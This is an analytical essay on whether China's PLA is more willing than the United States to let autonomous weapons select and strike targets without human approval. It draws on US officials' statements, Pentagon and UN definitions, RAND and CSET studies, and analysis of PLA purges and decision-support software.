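# Is China more willing than the United States to let machines make lethal decisions? What Chinese military writings show

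## What does it mean to remove a human from a lethal decision?

An autonomous weapon, once somebody has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For about a decade Western officials have said that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), would let such weapons kill without human approval sooner than American forces would. China has published no military policy that would settle the matter. Testing the claim means piecing together evidence from Chinese newspapers, journals, textbooks, purchases and diplomacy, then comparing it with what the United States requires and does.

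The claim is also vague, because "machines making lethal decisions" could describe a gun that shoots down incoming missiles on its own, a drone that hunts ships all day with its radio off, or a computer that starts a war. Many people who accept the gun would be appalled by a computer with that power.

### In, on and out of the loop

Lawyers and officers usually describe human control over a weapon by where the human stands relative to a "loop" of decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, set out three positions, and legal scholarship such as DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) still uses them. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon cannot strike until a person approves that strike. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects and strikes targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of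 the loop*, the weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets, and no one can step in.

A commander might send out a drone, armed with an explosive charge, to look for enemy warships at sea. The airframe, the radar and most of the software can be identical in all three cases. The cases differ in how the work is divided between the human and the machine.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
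|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The drone's radar picks up a ship | The drone's radar picks up a ship | The drone's radar picks up a ship |
| Identification | Software labels the ship an enemy destroyer and sends the picture to an operator | Software labels the ship an enemy destroyer, makes it the target and shows the operator | Software labels the ship an enemy destroyer and makes it the target |
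| Approval | The operator studies the picture and approves the strike | Nobody has to approve | Nobody has to approve |
| Strike | The drone attacks only after approval | The drone attacks unless the operator stops it | The drone attacks |
| Abort | The operator withholds approval | The operator has to notice a mistake and send a stop order in time | No person can call the drone off |

A drone with a human on the loop is already an autonomous weapon by the definition at the start, since nobody has to approve the strike. In practice, the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop matters when the operator is busy, confused or cut off and does nothing. A drone that needs approval will then not strike, while one that proceeds unless ordered to stop will go ahead with the strike.

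Today's drones depend on a continuous link to a human operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that most of them fall out of the sky or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance breaks that link. A designer who wants the drone to keep working has to decide beforehand what it will do without the link. If it continues the attack, the human who was on the loop at launch is out of the loop for the rest of the flight.

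Human control can fail when a supervisor misses something, as well as when the radio link drops. Suppose one officer watches forty drones and has six seconds to notice that one of them is targeting a hospital ship. Human Rights Watch put weapons with such limited supervision in the same category as weapons with none. Human approval can also become a formality. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer whom the organisation cites, supported autonomous weapons with a human override but saw no use in an operator who was "merely a rubber stamp".

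*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, goes further and treats the difference between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" as one of degree. It classifies a sentry gun as out of the loop because the gun selects and engages targets by itself, even though a commander can switch it off. It does the same with the US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which permit human control but react far faster than any supervisor. Yet it classifies as "on the loop" a self-aiming rifle that times its own shot at a target a person has chosen, which looks like a human in the loop by Human Rights Watch's definitions. People who use these three phrases do not always mean the same machines, and translation from Chinese can add to the confusion, so it is safer to ask who does what at each row of the table.

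### Which decision?

By the time the drone finds its warship, people have already made more important decisions. Political leaders chose to go to war, and a commander ordered a set number of drones to operate over a particular strait for twelve hours against one navy's warships. The remaining decisions are which ship to attack and when to fire. A machine could make any of these decisions while people make the rest, so "China will let AI decide" is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which decision.

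The glossary of *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, distinguishes choosing a target from choosing when to fire. It classes a weapon as only semi-autonomous if an operator selected the target and the machine chose when to fire. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, but not a general class or a particular model. An operator who orders a drone to sink the three ships that left port this morning has therefore chosen the targets, whereas an order to sink any destroyer in a strait leaves that choice to the drone.

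Governments have been converging on much the same position. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. According to another United Nations transcript from that month, the group takes a "specific group of targets" to mean a formation that personnel have picked out themselves. A system that works out for itself which objects within a class to attack can still count as autonomous. An earlier draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), stated more bluntly that a commander does not take a weapon out of the category by setting the parameters of the target beforehand.

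It is harder to tell whether a human or a machine made the decision to attack when the targets move after launch. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm on its way to a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, which raises the question of whether the drones may hunt them one by one. A flotilla can scatter too, and a drone that searches for its ships is making choices that the operator did not make.

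A force has good practical reasons to keep decisions on war and operations in human hands while leaving the choice of target and timing to machines. Speed is the obvious one, since governments deliberate over a war for days or weeks and staffs take hours over an operation, but a ship's crew may have seconds to shoot down a missile. Radio links matter at least as much, because a commander can give the orders for an operation before launch, when the link is good, but approval for a strike has to get through when the drone is closest to the enemy's jammers. People are also scarce. CSIS counts three to six people behind a single small drone strike in Ukraine, where Ukrainian forces use hundreds of thousands of drones a month. A force that wants to fly more drones than it has trained crews for will look for jobs to give to software, and picking out targets is one of the most laborious.

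Leaders who keep the decisions about war and operations control most of what they care about: whom to fight, where, for how long and within what limits. But a decision at one level can affect the others. During a standoff, a drone that sinks the wrong destroyer can start a war that leaders are still debating. Leaders who fear this have a reason to require human approval even for single shots.

Humans can also lose control of lethal decisions at the command level, even when no autonomous weapon is involved. A decision-support system is software that processes information and proposes options for a commander to decide on. The commander is formally in charge, but with ninety seconds and one recommended target, may have little basis for refusing. CSIS's paper argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover not just drones but any software that can itself select targets and direct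 force, because the choice of what to strike is increasingly made in such software. A system that only advises would still fall outside that wider definition, however hard its advice was to resist.

### What "more willing" could mean

Even after the decision is defined, "willing" could refer to four different things about an armed force. The first is declared policy, which is what a government tells its public and other states. The second is doctrine, the binding guidance by which a force trains and fights, as distinct from articles and speeches about future war. The third is the design of weapons, meaning what engineers have made them able to do without a person. The fourth is conduct under pressure, when a war is going badly and the radio links are down.

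Evidence of a declared policy does not settle whether the policy is binding or whether engineers follow it, as a US case shows. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI. When the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most had taken at least first steps to follow them, and some projects were at an early stage. The tenets had also not become a binding rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that they are in a memo, not a department instruction.

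Practice can also be stricter than policy. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission with an operator on the loop, but according to Just Security, its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final call on every target. A foreign analyst who had only the marketing material would have concluded that the United States fields a drone that attacks without approval, and analysts of Chinese drones often have only such material to work from.

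A weapon's use in war can also differ from its manufacturer's description. The Turkish firm STM says that a human operator carries out its Kargu-2 drone's strikes from start to finish. A 2021 UN report on the war in Libya described Kargu-2s attacking convoys and retreating fighters with no data link between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted fully autonomously, which STM disputes.

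Evidence from a war in full view doesn't settle the argument either. Ukrainian intelligence has called Russia's V2U drone autonomous. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls it fully autonomous, right after stating that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. If specialists can't consistently classify a weapon in daily use, they will struggle with the PLA, which has fought no major war since 1979 and whose conduct under pressure they can only infer.

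Chinese diplomats' promises and tenders for drones that pick their own targets are evidence about declared policy and weapon design, respectively. Neither can establish what a PLA commander would do if jamming kept a weapon's requests for approval from getting through.

### The PLA and intelligentized warfare

The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party. Mao Zedong said in 1938 that "the party commands the gun", and the party still rejects any proposal to make the PLA an army of the state. The Central Military Commission, a party body that Xi Jinping chairs, commands the PLA. Units from the regiment upward have a party committee and a political commissar equal in status to the commander. The commissar oversees discipline and political education, carries out the committee's decisions and reports to the party committee above.

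Chinese military writers place artificial intelligence in the third of three overlapping stages of modernisation. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) describes these stages using official documents and Chinese journals. Mechanization gave the force engines, armour and modern ships and aircraft. Informatization added information technology to improve command, guide precision strikes and make use of space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. Intelligentization is the use of AI and other advanced technology throughout the force, and the PLA calls the kind of war such a force would fight "intelligentized warfare". In a 2017 speech to the party congress, Xi called for basic mechanization and progress on informatization by 2020, and urged the PLA to speed up intelligentization. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, has called this third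 stage a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors.

Intelligentized warfare covers much more than autonomous weapons. The Chinese authors Bresnick read also expect better sensors, quicker command decisions, more precise targeting, drone swarms and fewer soldiers at the front. But a pilot who steers a drone from a bunker a thousand kilometres away has left the battlefield and is still in the loop, so when a Chinese article predicts battlefields without people, it may imply nothing about who approves a strike. Official texts do little to clarify this, because the PLA has released no guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare. Bresnick considers the term deliberately vague.

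That leaves five kinds of Chinese source that bear on who would approve a strike:

- *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, prints news and commentary, including essays on future war.
- Journals carry articles that PLA officers, defence engineers and civilian academics write for one another; Bresnick's search found 130 on military AI from 2020 to 2022.
- Textbooks from the PLA's academies teach officers about strategy and the conduct of campaigns.
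- Procurement notices list the equipment and software that the PLA wants to buy, sometimes with technical requirements.
- Diplomatic papers give the government's position to other states, above all in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons.

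## Who says China would take humans out first, and why?

The claim about China comes largely from American defence officials. Robert Work, Frank Kendall and Mark Esper have each made it publicly more than once. Their exact wording matters because a plausible motive is enough to support saying that China *might* hand lethal decisions to machines, but saying that it *does* requires evidence of an actual weapon or order.

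### From "might" to "will"

Work, then deputy secretary of defense, addressed the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on 14 December 2015. The transcript, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), shows him offering a "hypothesis" that authoritarian regimes, which regard people as the weak link, "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". He then asked himself, "Why do I know that?", which suggests he was more confident than the word "hypothesis" implies.

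Work based his answer on Soviet plans for a "reconnaissance strike complex", a network that joins sensors to guided weapons. He said Soviet planners meant to automate all of it. He also quoted Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, who expected robotic units that could conduct operations independently. On China, he said only that it was "investing heavily in robotics and autonomy". The United States was investing too, and Work was arguing for it to invest more.

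Rugg left out this hedge in *The Pentagon Is Worried About Killer Robots From China and Russia*, writing that Work had "predicted" this turn to autonomous designs. Work sounded more cautious at a Washington Post event in March 2016. In the Daily Herald's paraphrase, he said authoritarian regimes might find independent weapons more attractive because they concentrate the power to act in a handful of leaders. This is a separate argument, about centralised authority, and it can also be used to support the opposite conclusion.

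According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Battlefield Transformations*, Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said American forces would keep human control of lethal weapons and added, "I'm not sure that others will." He named no country and gave no evidence for this doubt.

Esper made the most specific statement about China in November 2019, when he was secretary of defense. In *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, he said Chinese manufacturers "are selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy", including lethal strikes. He named no model, though reporters connected the remark with the Blowfish, a small armed helicopter drone. He was describing how companies advertise their drones, and he did not say that the PLA had bought such drones or would let them fire without approval.

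He was more careful in a later speech, where he said the manufacturers sell autonomous drones that "they claim can conduct lethal targeted strikes". *Would Russia Or China Unleash AI Weapons Without Human Control*, a National Interest article that covered the speech, contrasts China with American guidelines that supposedly require a human in the loop, but Directive 3000.09 has no such requirement.

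Kendall became much blunter as Air Force secretary. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he told a defence forum in December 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He was talking about war in general, and his own service was included. By July 2024 he was predicting what adversaries would do. "Our adversaries won't be bothered by this at all," he said in Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024), adding that they "will field systems" without regard to collateral damage.

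The reporters added the phrase "namely China" in that article themselves, and they quote no evidence from Kendall for the forecast. He also said adversaries would be more inclined to relax their constraints as the fighting got harder, which implies that they have some constraints. In *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, an excerpt from his 2026 book *Lethal Autonomy*, he is just as certain but less specific: "Some nation-states and groups will not hesitate to embrace this opportunity".

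These officials worded their claims more strongly over a decade, but the evidence about China they offered in public never went much beyond investment and sales brochures. They may know things they can't say. The best public check on that is *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020), an unclassified study that the US Air Force commissioned from the RAND Corporation in fiscal year 2017. The researchers also read classified sources to avoid making false statements about foreign weapons. They knew of no fully autonomous Chinese weapon, fielded or under development, although they thought some Chinese weapons could probably run without a human in the loop after a software change. Their research ended in September 2018, so it tells us about the period of Work's speeches but little about that of Kendall's later ones.

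### Eighteen seconds

Officials give several reasons for expecting machines to take over, and speed is the one anybody can check with arithmetic. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile flying just above the waves as it comes over the horizon, about 30 km away. At 1.7 km a second, about five times the speed of sound, the missile will arrive in 30 ÷ 1.7 = 17.6 seconds.

The crew can't use all of that time. In this example, the radar and its software take four seconds to confirm the track and label it a threat, and an officer takes eight seconds to read the display and approve. The interceptor averages 1 km a second and must meet the missile at least 3 km from the ship. The missile reaches that point after 15.9 seconds, and the interceptor needs three seconds to get there, so the crew must launch it by 12.9 seconds. These figures are illustrative, but they give a sense of how tight the schedule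 is.

| Event | Seconds after detection | Distance of the missile |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the missile | 0 | 30 km |
| Software confirms the threat | 4 | 23.2 km |
| Officer approves | 12 | 9.6 km |
| Last useful launch | 12.9 | 8.1 km |
| Missile hits the ship | 17.6 | 0 km |

The officer approves the launch in time, with less than a second to spare. If two missiles arrive together and each needs its own approval, the second approval comes at 20 seconds, after the ship has been hit. Without the approval step, the interceptor can launch at four seconds and meet the missile about 8.6 km from the ship.

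Armed forces accepted this logic long ago. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s. In his 2015 speech, Work cited Israel's Iron Dome, whose software calculates where incoming rockets will land and holds fire on those that will hit empty ground. Even defensive automation carries risks. Scharre mentioned friendly fire by the American Patriot system in 2003, and if a defence system misidentifies an airliner, it has no more time to correct the mistake than a human would have had to approve the shot.

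The argument also applies to swarms, because they require so many decisions. An officer who spent eight seconds on each of fifty drones would need 400 seconds, and the attack may be over in sixty. Jamming is worse still, because a request for approval that never gets through will never be answered.

The same ship has 100 seconds to deal with a slower missile, flying at 0.3 km a second, which gives an officer time to ask a question before approving the shot. For a planned strike on a fixed target such as a runway, the argument fails altogether. Planners can choose the target days ahead, and a cruise missile that flies 1,000 km at 0.25 km a second will be in the air for more than an hour, so eight seconds of human approval before launch make no difference to the attacker. Between these extremes are targets such as a mobile missile launcher that will drive off in ten minutes, where a human can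 stay in the loop only if the staff works fast enough.

Kendall's warning that a force with a human in the loop will lose is therefore true only of some fights. He did allow for human supervision, but according to the U.S. Air Force account, he added that anyone who tries to intervene will also lose. A supervisor who can't intervene without losing is effectively out of the loop.

None of this is specific to China. A Chinese destroyer and an American destroyer facing the same missile have the same 17.6 seconds. If the PLA automated its air defences more than the US Navy did, the reason might be that it expected to face more missiles, or faster ones. The speed argument explains why any modern force would want machines to make some lethal decisions, but only a difference between the two countries could explain why China would hand over more of them, or do so sooner.

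### Fewer people who can say no

The difference American officials cite most often is that fewer people in China could stop such a weapon. In the United States, a plan to remove the approval step could leak to a newspaper. The opposition in Congress could hold hearings or try to cut the funding, somebody could sue, and engineers could refuse to do the work. In 2018 Google decided to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested. The PLA doesn't face a free press, independent courts or an opposition party with a vote on its budget.

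In 2019, Esper said that American companies can choose whom they work with, whereas Beijing can coerce Chinese industry and academia into supporting its efforts.

Morgan and colleagues at RAND interviewed 29 experts, surveyed about 2,500 Americans and read Chinese and Russian writing on military AI. They concluded that China and Russia "do not appear to have the same ethical concerns as the United States". They did find Chinese critics of autonomous weapons, including academics and the founder of a technology company who called for a ban. But China had no equivalent of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition that lobbies for such a ban, and the researchers found it hard to imagine a large Chinese AI company refusing a significant military contract if the government pressed it to accept. They also found that China had hardly any process for checking whether new weapons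 comply with international law, a review that American programmes must pass.

This is a strong case that the Chinese leadership could remove the human from a weapon with less trouble at home, but it does not show that the leadership would do so. Reporters and judges also do not constrain the PLA when it decides how much authority to give its junior officers, yet RAND's team describes a force that is reluctant to delegate.

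Several reasons for keeping a human in the loop have nothing to do with public opinion. No commander wants a weapon an enemy can hack, or one that behaves unpredictably and might lead to a larger war. Morgan and colleagues thought Beijing cared about these dangers, possibly more than some other governments, because its political culture emphasises central control. If these are the main reasons for keeping humans involved, a lack of protest makes less difference than the officials suggest.

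China has given up one inhumane weapon and kept others. After it signed the international ban on blinding lasers, it stopped making the ZM-87, a laser designed to blind people permanently, though no Chinese newspaper or court forced it to. RAND's researchers couldn't tell whether the motive was technical, moral or political, and they were uneasy about newer Chinese lasers that come close to breaking the ban. China still openly makes landmines and cluster munitions, which are banned by treaties that neither it nor the United States has signed. China's government has few domestic critics, and this record is roughly what one would expect if it weighs each weapon on its merits.

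The American constraints are also easy to overrate. When employee protests led Google to withdraw from Project Maven, the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

The Air Force had asked whether ethical or cultural limits gave China, Russia or the United States a weakness that an opponent could exploit. The two sides' limits looked unequal, but RAND's researchers found no specific weakness that gave either side a military advantage. They added that the technology was advancing quickly and that falling behind could have serious consequences.

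### "How would we respond?"

Because of that worry about falling behind, a belief about China starts to affect American weapons. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Work had asked "how would we respond?" if America's rivals "go to Terminators" and the machines decide badly but more quickly than people do.

An opponent who decides badly can still be dangerous if it decides quickly. Suppose the rival's machine takes two seconds per shot and picks a real enemy three times in five, while a crew with a human in the loop takes ten seconds and is right nineteen times in twenty. By the time the crew is ready for its first shot, the machine has fired five, three of them at real enemies. The other two may have sunk a ferry and one of its own side's patrol boats. Those mistakes are terrible, but if a single hit puts the crew out of action, the crew never gets to use its better judgement.

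The slower side could automate its own decisions, but it could also put out decoys, spread its ships apart or jam the sensors on which the opponent's machine relies, since a weapon that decides badly can be fooled. Scharre sees strong competitive pressure to take humans out of the loop in certain kinds of fighting, but he also thinks human judgement is worth keeping, above all where a mistake could escalate a crisis. He draws an analogy with the stock market, where algorithms trade in milliseconds and have caused sudden crashes. Exchanges can halt trading when prices move too violently, but nobody can halt a "flash war" between two automated forces.

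At the Washington Post event in 2016, Work himself said, "We will not delegate lethal authority for a machine to make a decision" (Pellerin, 2016, in *Work*, the Defense Department's report of the event). He made an exception for things that happen faster than human reaction time, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But the opponent helps to decide how fast things happen. If American planners come to believe that China will let its drones fire without approval, more kinds of combat will seem too fast for a human and fall under the exception, even if the rule stays the same.

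The belief doesn't have to be true to have this effect, and it would be very hard to disprove. In a modern weapon, Kendall explains in his book, the difference between human control and full autonomy is whether a person or the software closes a digital switch that permits the shot, and a designer can let the software do it. Outsiders could rule this out only with detailed design information and very intrusive inspections, which he says nations won't accept. He concludes that a ban would be unenforceable. By the same reasoning, China could keep a human in the loop of every weapon it owns and have no convincing way to show it. Kendall also reports hearing several liberal democracies say publicly that they will pursue these technologies for fear that "less principled nations" will.

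RAND's advice to the Air Force has the same structure. Morgan and colleagues recommended a human in the loop for most lethal weapons, with full autonomy available for some when the tactical situation required it. If an adversary began to use fully autonomous weapons, American forces "should be able to match this escalation". That is reasonable planning, but it requires building and testing the weapons beforehand. To a Chinese analyst, an American arsenal ready to respond with full autonomy would look much like one ready to use it first.

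Kendall expected China's scruples to weaken under pressure, and RAND's survey suggests the American public's would too. Respondents objected to autonomous weapons that kill, but were more willing to allow them if American forces were losing a battle, especially if the enemy was already using such weapons.

Chinese writers use the United States in a similar way, up to a point. *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined 58 journal articles by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics, published from 2016 to 2020, just after Work's speech. The writers tended to overestimate American military AI, at times because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of US spending and forces. CSET compares this to the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans believed the Soviet Union had built far more long-range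 missiles than it had. The Chinese writers frequently cited their own gap with the United States as a reason to speed up research and investment in AI and intelligent weapons.

But they feared American capability. They worried that an AI-enabled American anti-ship missile and similar weapons would overwhelm Chinese air defences or leave China too little time to respond to an attack. Kendall, by contrast, complains that the other side won't care whom its machines kill. The Chinese worry is a reason to spend more on AI, which could go into better radar as easily as into a drone that picks its own targets, but it isn't by itself a reason to drop human approval. The same Chinese authors also thought that AI could increase the risk of miscalculation, and worried that an enemy could deceive their own systems with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make software misread data.

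CSET advised American leaders to weigh the drawbacks of particular AI weapons before racing to build them. It could not say whether China would hold back if American leaders did.

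## Does party control favour machine decisions or work against them?

Chinese and American crews have the same few seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, so both countries have the same reason to automate that decision. A government that could drop human approval without protest at home may still prefer to keep it. For China to hand over lethal decisions sooner, its leaders would need a motive that American leaders lack. The motive usually suggested is the Communist Party's distrust of its own officers, but some analysts doubt that the party would ever trust a weapon to choose its own targets.

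### Distrusted generals, obedient machines

In Work's version of the argument, party leaders do not trust their officers to use their own judgement, while a machine carries out its orders and has no ambitions, friends or doubts. Leaders will therefore give a machine any job it can do. They also benefit from having fewer people between their order and the shot.

The first step is hard to dispute in 2026. In 2022 the Central Military Commission consisted of Xi and six officers, and the party has since purged five of them. It expelled the former defence minister Li Shangfu in June 2024, then a vice chairman, He Weidong, and the head of political work, Miao Hua, in October 2025, according to The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026). In January 2026 the authorities began investigating the senior vice chairman, Zhang Youxia, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the department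 that plans operations. The charges against Zhang included disloyalty and forming factions, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*. By February, CSIS had counted more than 100 senior officers removed since 2022.

The only officer left on the commission is Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in political work and led the military's anti-corruption body. The party's Central Committee promoted him to the Politburo in late October, as NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reported, but the commission's five vacant seats were not filled. Deputies are standing in as chief of the Joint Staff and director of political work, according to HeadTopics' *中共軍トップ5人が粛清、指導体制麻痺で空席が相次ぐ*, a Japanese report on the purges. It adds that nobody with a background in operational command remains on the commission.

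The second step is doubtful because Xi has been removing generals, while an autonomous weapon replaces a drone operator or a weapons officer on a ship. A disloyal general would be at least as dangerous with drones under his command, and perhaps more so, since a human crew might refuse to fire on the party's headquarters and a drone would not. Xi could guard against this by having his own staff release every weapon, but then a more senior human would be making the decision.

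To rely on machines, the party also has to trust the people who build and program them, and it has doubts about those people too. HeadTopics counts 34 Central Committee members removed at the October meeting. Sixteen were soldiers, and eight were civilians from large state-owned arms makers.

### Software for inexperienced commanders

Another argument for machine decisions is that if experienced commanders are scarce, software could perhaps do some of their thinking. The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, and Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, describes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli as the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience (Lim 2026, in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*).

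*AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, says China is already trying this with detailed war games, predictive models and planning algorithms. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, says simulations could be used to train troops who have never fought and to generate data for an eventual "command brain", which is still a distant prospect. She adds that if corruption persists in the high ranks, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to get around disloyal officers.

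*China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by CSET researchers Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, is based on thousands of PLA procurement requests. They write that China's leaders do not trust the chain of command and worry that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. Decision-support systems could help by anticipating an enemy's movements, and the PLA "may be tempted" to use them as alternatives to a weak and inexperienced officer corps.

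*China's Military AI Wish List*, a longer study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), says in its summary that the PLA views these systems as a way to compensate for its officers' perceived weaknesses. Its takeaways say only that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in them for this reason. Procurement requests describe what the software should do, so researchers usually have to find the motive elsewhere. The study also mentions similar American, Israeli and Ukrainian systems, which nobody attributes to those governments distrusting their officers.

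A bigger problem with using this argument to predict killer drones is that a decision-support system only gives advice. Suppose a PLA brigade commander must choose which of three enemy radars to hit. The software ranks them and recommends one, the commander agrees, and a missile crew fires. The software may have done most of the analysis, but a human approved the strike.

Suppose a seasoned commander without advisory software plans a mission himself and sends out a drone to attack any radar that starts transmitting. The drone will strike without anyone's approval. An army can allow this whether or not it uses software to advise its commanders, and it can use such software without allowing unapproved strikes. Evidence that China wants software to advise weak commanders is therefore not evidence that Chinese weapons will fire unapproved.

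The two problems overlap when approval becomes a formality, because inexperienced commanders, who are the most likely to need the software's advice, are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

Decision-support software can also strengthen control from above. Probasco and colleagues point out that it can centralise command of many weapons at once, and they found one request for simultaneous control of more than 80 aircraft. A headquarters that can direct 80 drones has less reason to let them choose their own targets, unless jamming cuts its link to them.

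A centralised army may not get much out of advice from AI systems. CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* suggests that the PLA's centralised decision-making may inhibit its use of these systems. If a battalion commander has to refer a decision to his superiors and wait an hour for an answer, software that gives him three good options in ten seconds saves him little time.

### Weapons the party cannot discipline

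Elsa Kania, who studies Chinese military technology, raised the opposite argument in Peck's *Killer Robots Using AI Could Transform Warfare And China Might Hate That* when she asked whether a military that often seems unwilling to grant autonomy to its officers and soldiers would be willing to embrace it in machines.

The party controls the army through its people. Commissars educate them, committees watch them, discipline inspectors investigate them, and the party decides who gets promoted and who goes to prison. These methods work because officers care about their careers and their freedom, so they have no effect on target-recognition software.

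The most obvious danger is a weapon that acts outside its orders. An officer who misunderstands an order can ask for clarification, and his superiors can ask him afterwards to explain his reasoning. Neither safeguard applies to a drone that mistakes a coastguard cutter for a destroyer, and dozens of drones with the same software may make the same mistake at once.

An autonomous weapon could also start a fight the party did not choose, for instance by sinking the wrong ship during a standoff over Taiwan. The Verge's *China is worried an AI arms race could lead to accidental war* reports that Chinese experts and politicians have worried about this kind of war. Any government would, but the risk should especially concern a leader who reserves decisions about war for himself.

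The last danger is that nobody would be to blame. According to Lim, a 2025 article in *PLA Daily* says that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Of the three dangers, this one seems to constrain the party least, because somebody always orders the launch and the party can punish that person. It may constrain officers more. A colonel who expects a drone's mistake to end his career has good reason to approve each strike himself or to ask for the order in writing.

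All this gives the party reasons to avoid weapons it can't control, but many weapons that fire without approval are still fairly tightly controlled. A ship's gun that shoots only at incoming missiles, and only after the captain switches it on, will not start a war over Taiwan. Kania's question is much harder to answer for a drone that roams a strait for twelve hours.

### False reports as training data

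Lim's 2026 article describes a problem Xi would face if he replaced his officers with software. Xi has removed senior commanders he did not trust, which gives the remaining officers a strong incentive to report what the leadership wants to hear. Decision-support systems were supposed to make up for bad human judgement, but they take in these officers' dishonest reports, and developers may train future models on the same reports.

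Suppose an operation needs 100 working missile launchers. Three brigades have 40 launchers each, of which 26 work, but each commander reports that 38 do. The planning software adds up the reports and shows 114 working launchers, 14 more than the operation needs. Only 78 actually work, so the operation is 22 short.

A staff officer would see the same false reports, but one with twenty years in the army might know that everybody exaggerates, cut the total by a quarter and order a halt at about 85. Software could learn to make the same correction from past exercises in which launchers failed to turn up, but not if the brigades faked the exercise results too.

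Lim expects much less damage to systems that rely mainly on sensors, such as those for targeting and undersea tracking. An officer's fear of his superiors does not change what a camera records. Sensor-driven systems do have other data problems that purges did not cause. According to the Foreign Affairs article, the PLA lacks many of the classified images and radar signatures it needs to train them.

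The distinction between reports and sensors is sound, but it only covers the data that goes into the software. People also test weapons and write up the results. If a drone recognises 70 of 100 targets in a trial and the unit reports 95, the leadership will trust a bad weapon even though nobody has altered the images. Frightened officers could therefore help put an autonomous weapon into service that their superiors would have rejected had they known the real results.

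Only part of Lim's chain of events has evidence behind it. The Central Military Commission issued disciplinary regulations at the end of 2025 that warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", so the leadership evidently thinks units lie about their readiness. That doesn't show that the purges made the lying worse. Officers can exaggerate to win promotion or hide theft even without a purge, and the new rules also give them a reason to be honest. Lim found no *PLA Daily* article that connects fear of the purges to bad data for AI, though he accepts that the subject may be unprintable. He cites no Chinese system that has given bad advice for this reason.

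FPRI had already argued in 2025 that if intelligence officers tell Xi what he expects to hear, the PLA's models could end up with sanitised data and overestimate the PLA's strength.

Lim also thinks Xi can tolerate the damage. In August he wrote that Xi could reshuffle the commission with a single Central Committee meeting, and that his failure to hold one suggested he found the vacancies acceptable. The October meeting left the seats empty, which fits Lim's view. HeadTopics interprets the same vacancies as a sign that Xi is struggling to fix a problem he created. By custom, the next meeting would come just before the party congress in autumn 2027.

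If Lim is right, the purges do the most harm to the software that would stand in for weak commanders, and much less to software that lets a drone recognise a ship. Leaders who recognised this might keep humans in charge at headquarters but still automate the decision to fire.

### Execution and initiative

Work treats an autonomous weapon as a perfectly obedient soldier, while Kania's question suggests it is more like a junior officer who makes his own decisions. Either description can fit, depending on how much the leaders have decided before launch.

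Automating execution means people choose the fight, place, time and target, and a machine does the rest. Automating initiative means the machine also chooses whom to attack, or whether to start or widen a fight. A party that insists on central control can want to automate much of the execution but hardly any of the initiative.

*"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) quotes a missile designer at a state-owned arms company who seems to have had something like this in mind. He expected future cruise missiles to have a very high level of autonomy, and said commanders would be able to control them in real time, fire and forget them, or give them new tasks in flight. A missile that nobody can recall needs no initiative to fly to a runway that planners picked the day before, but it needs quite a lot to find a ship and sink it.

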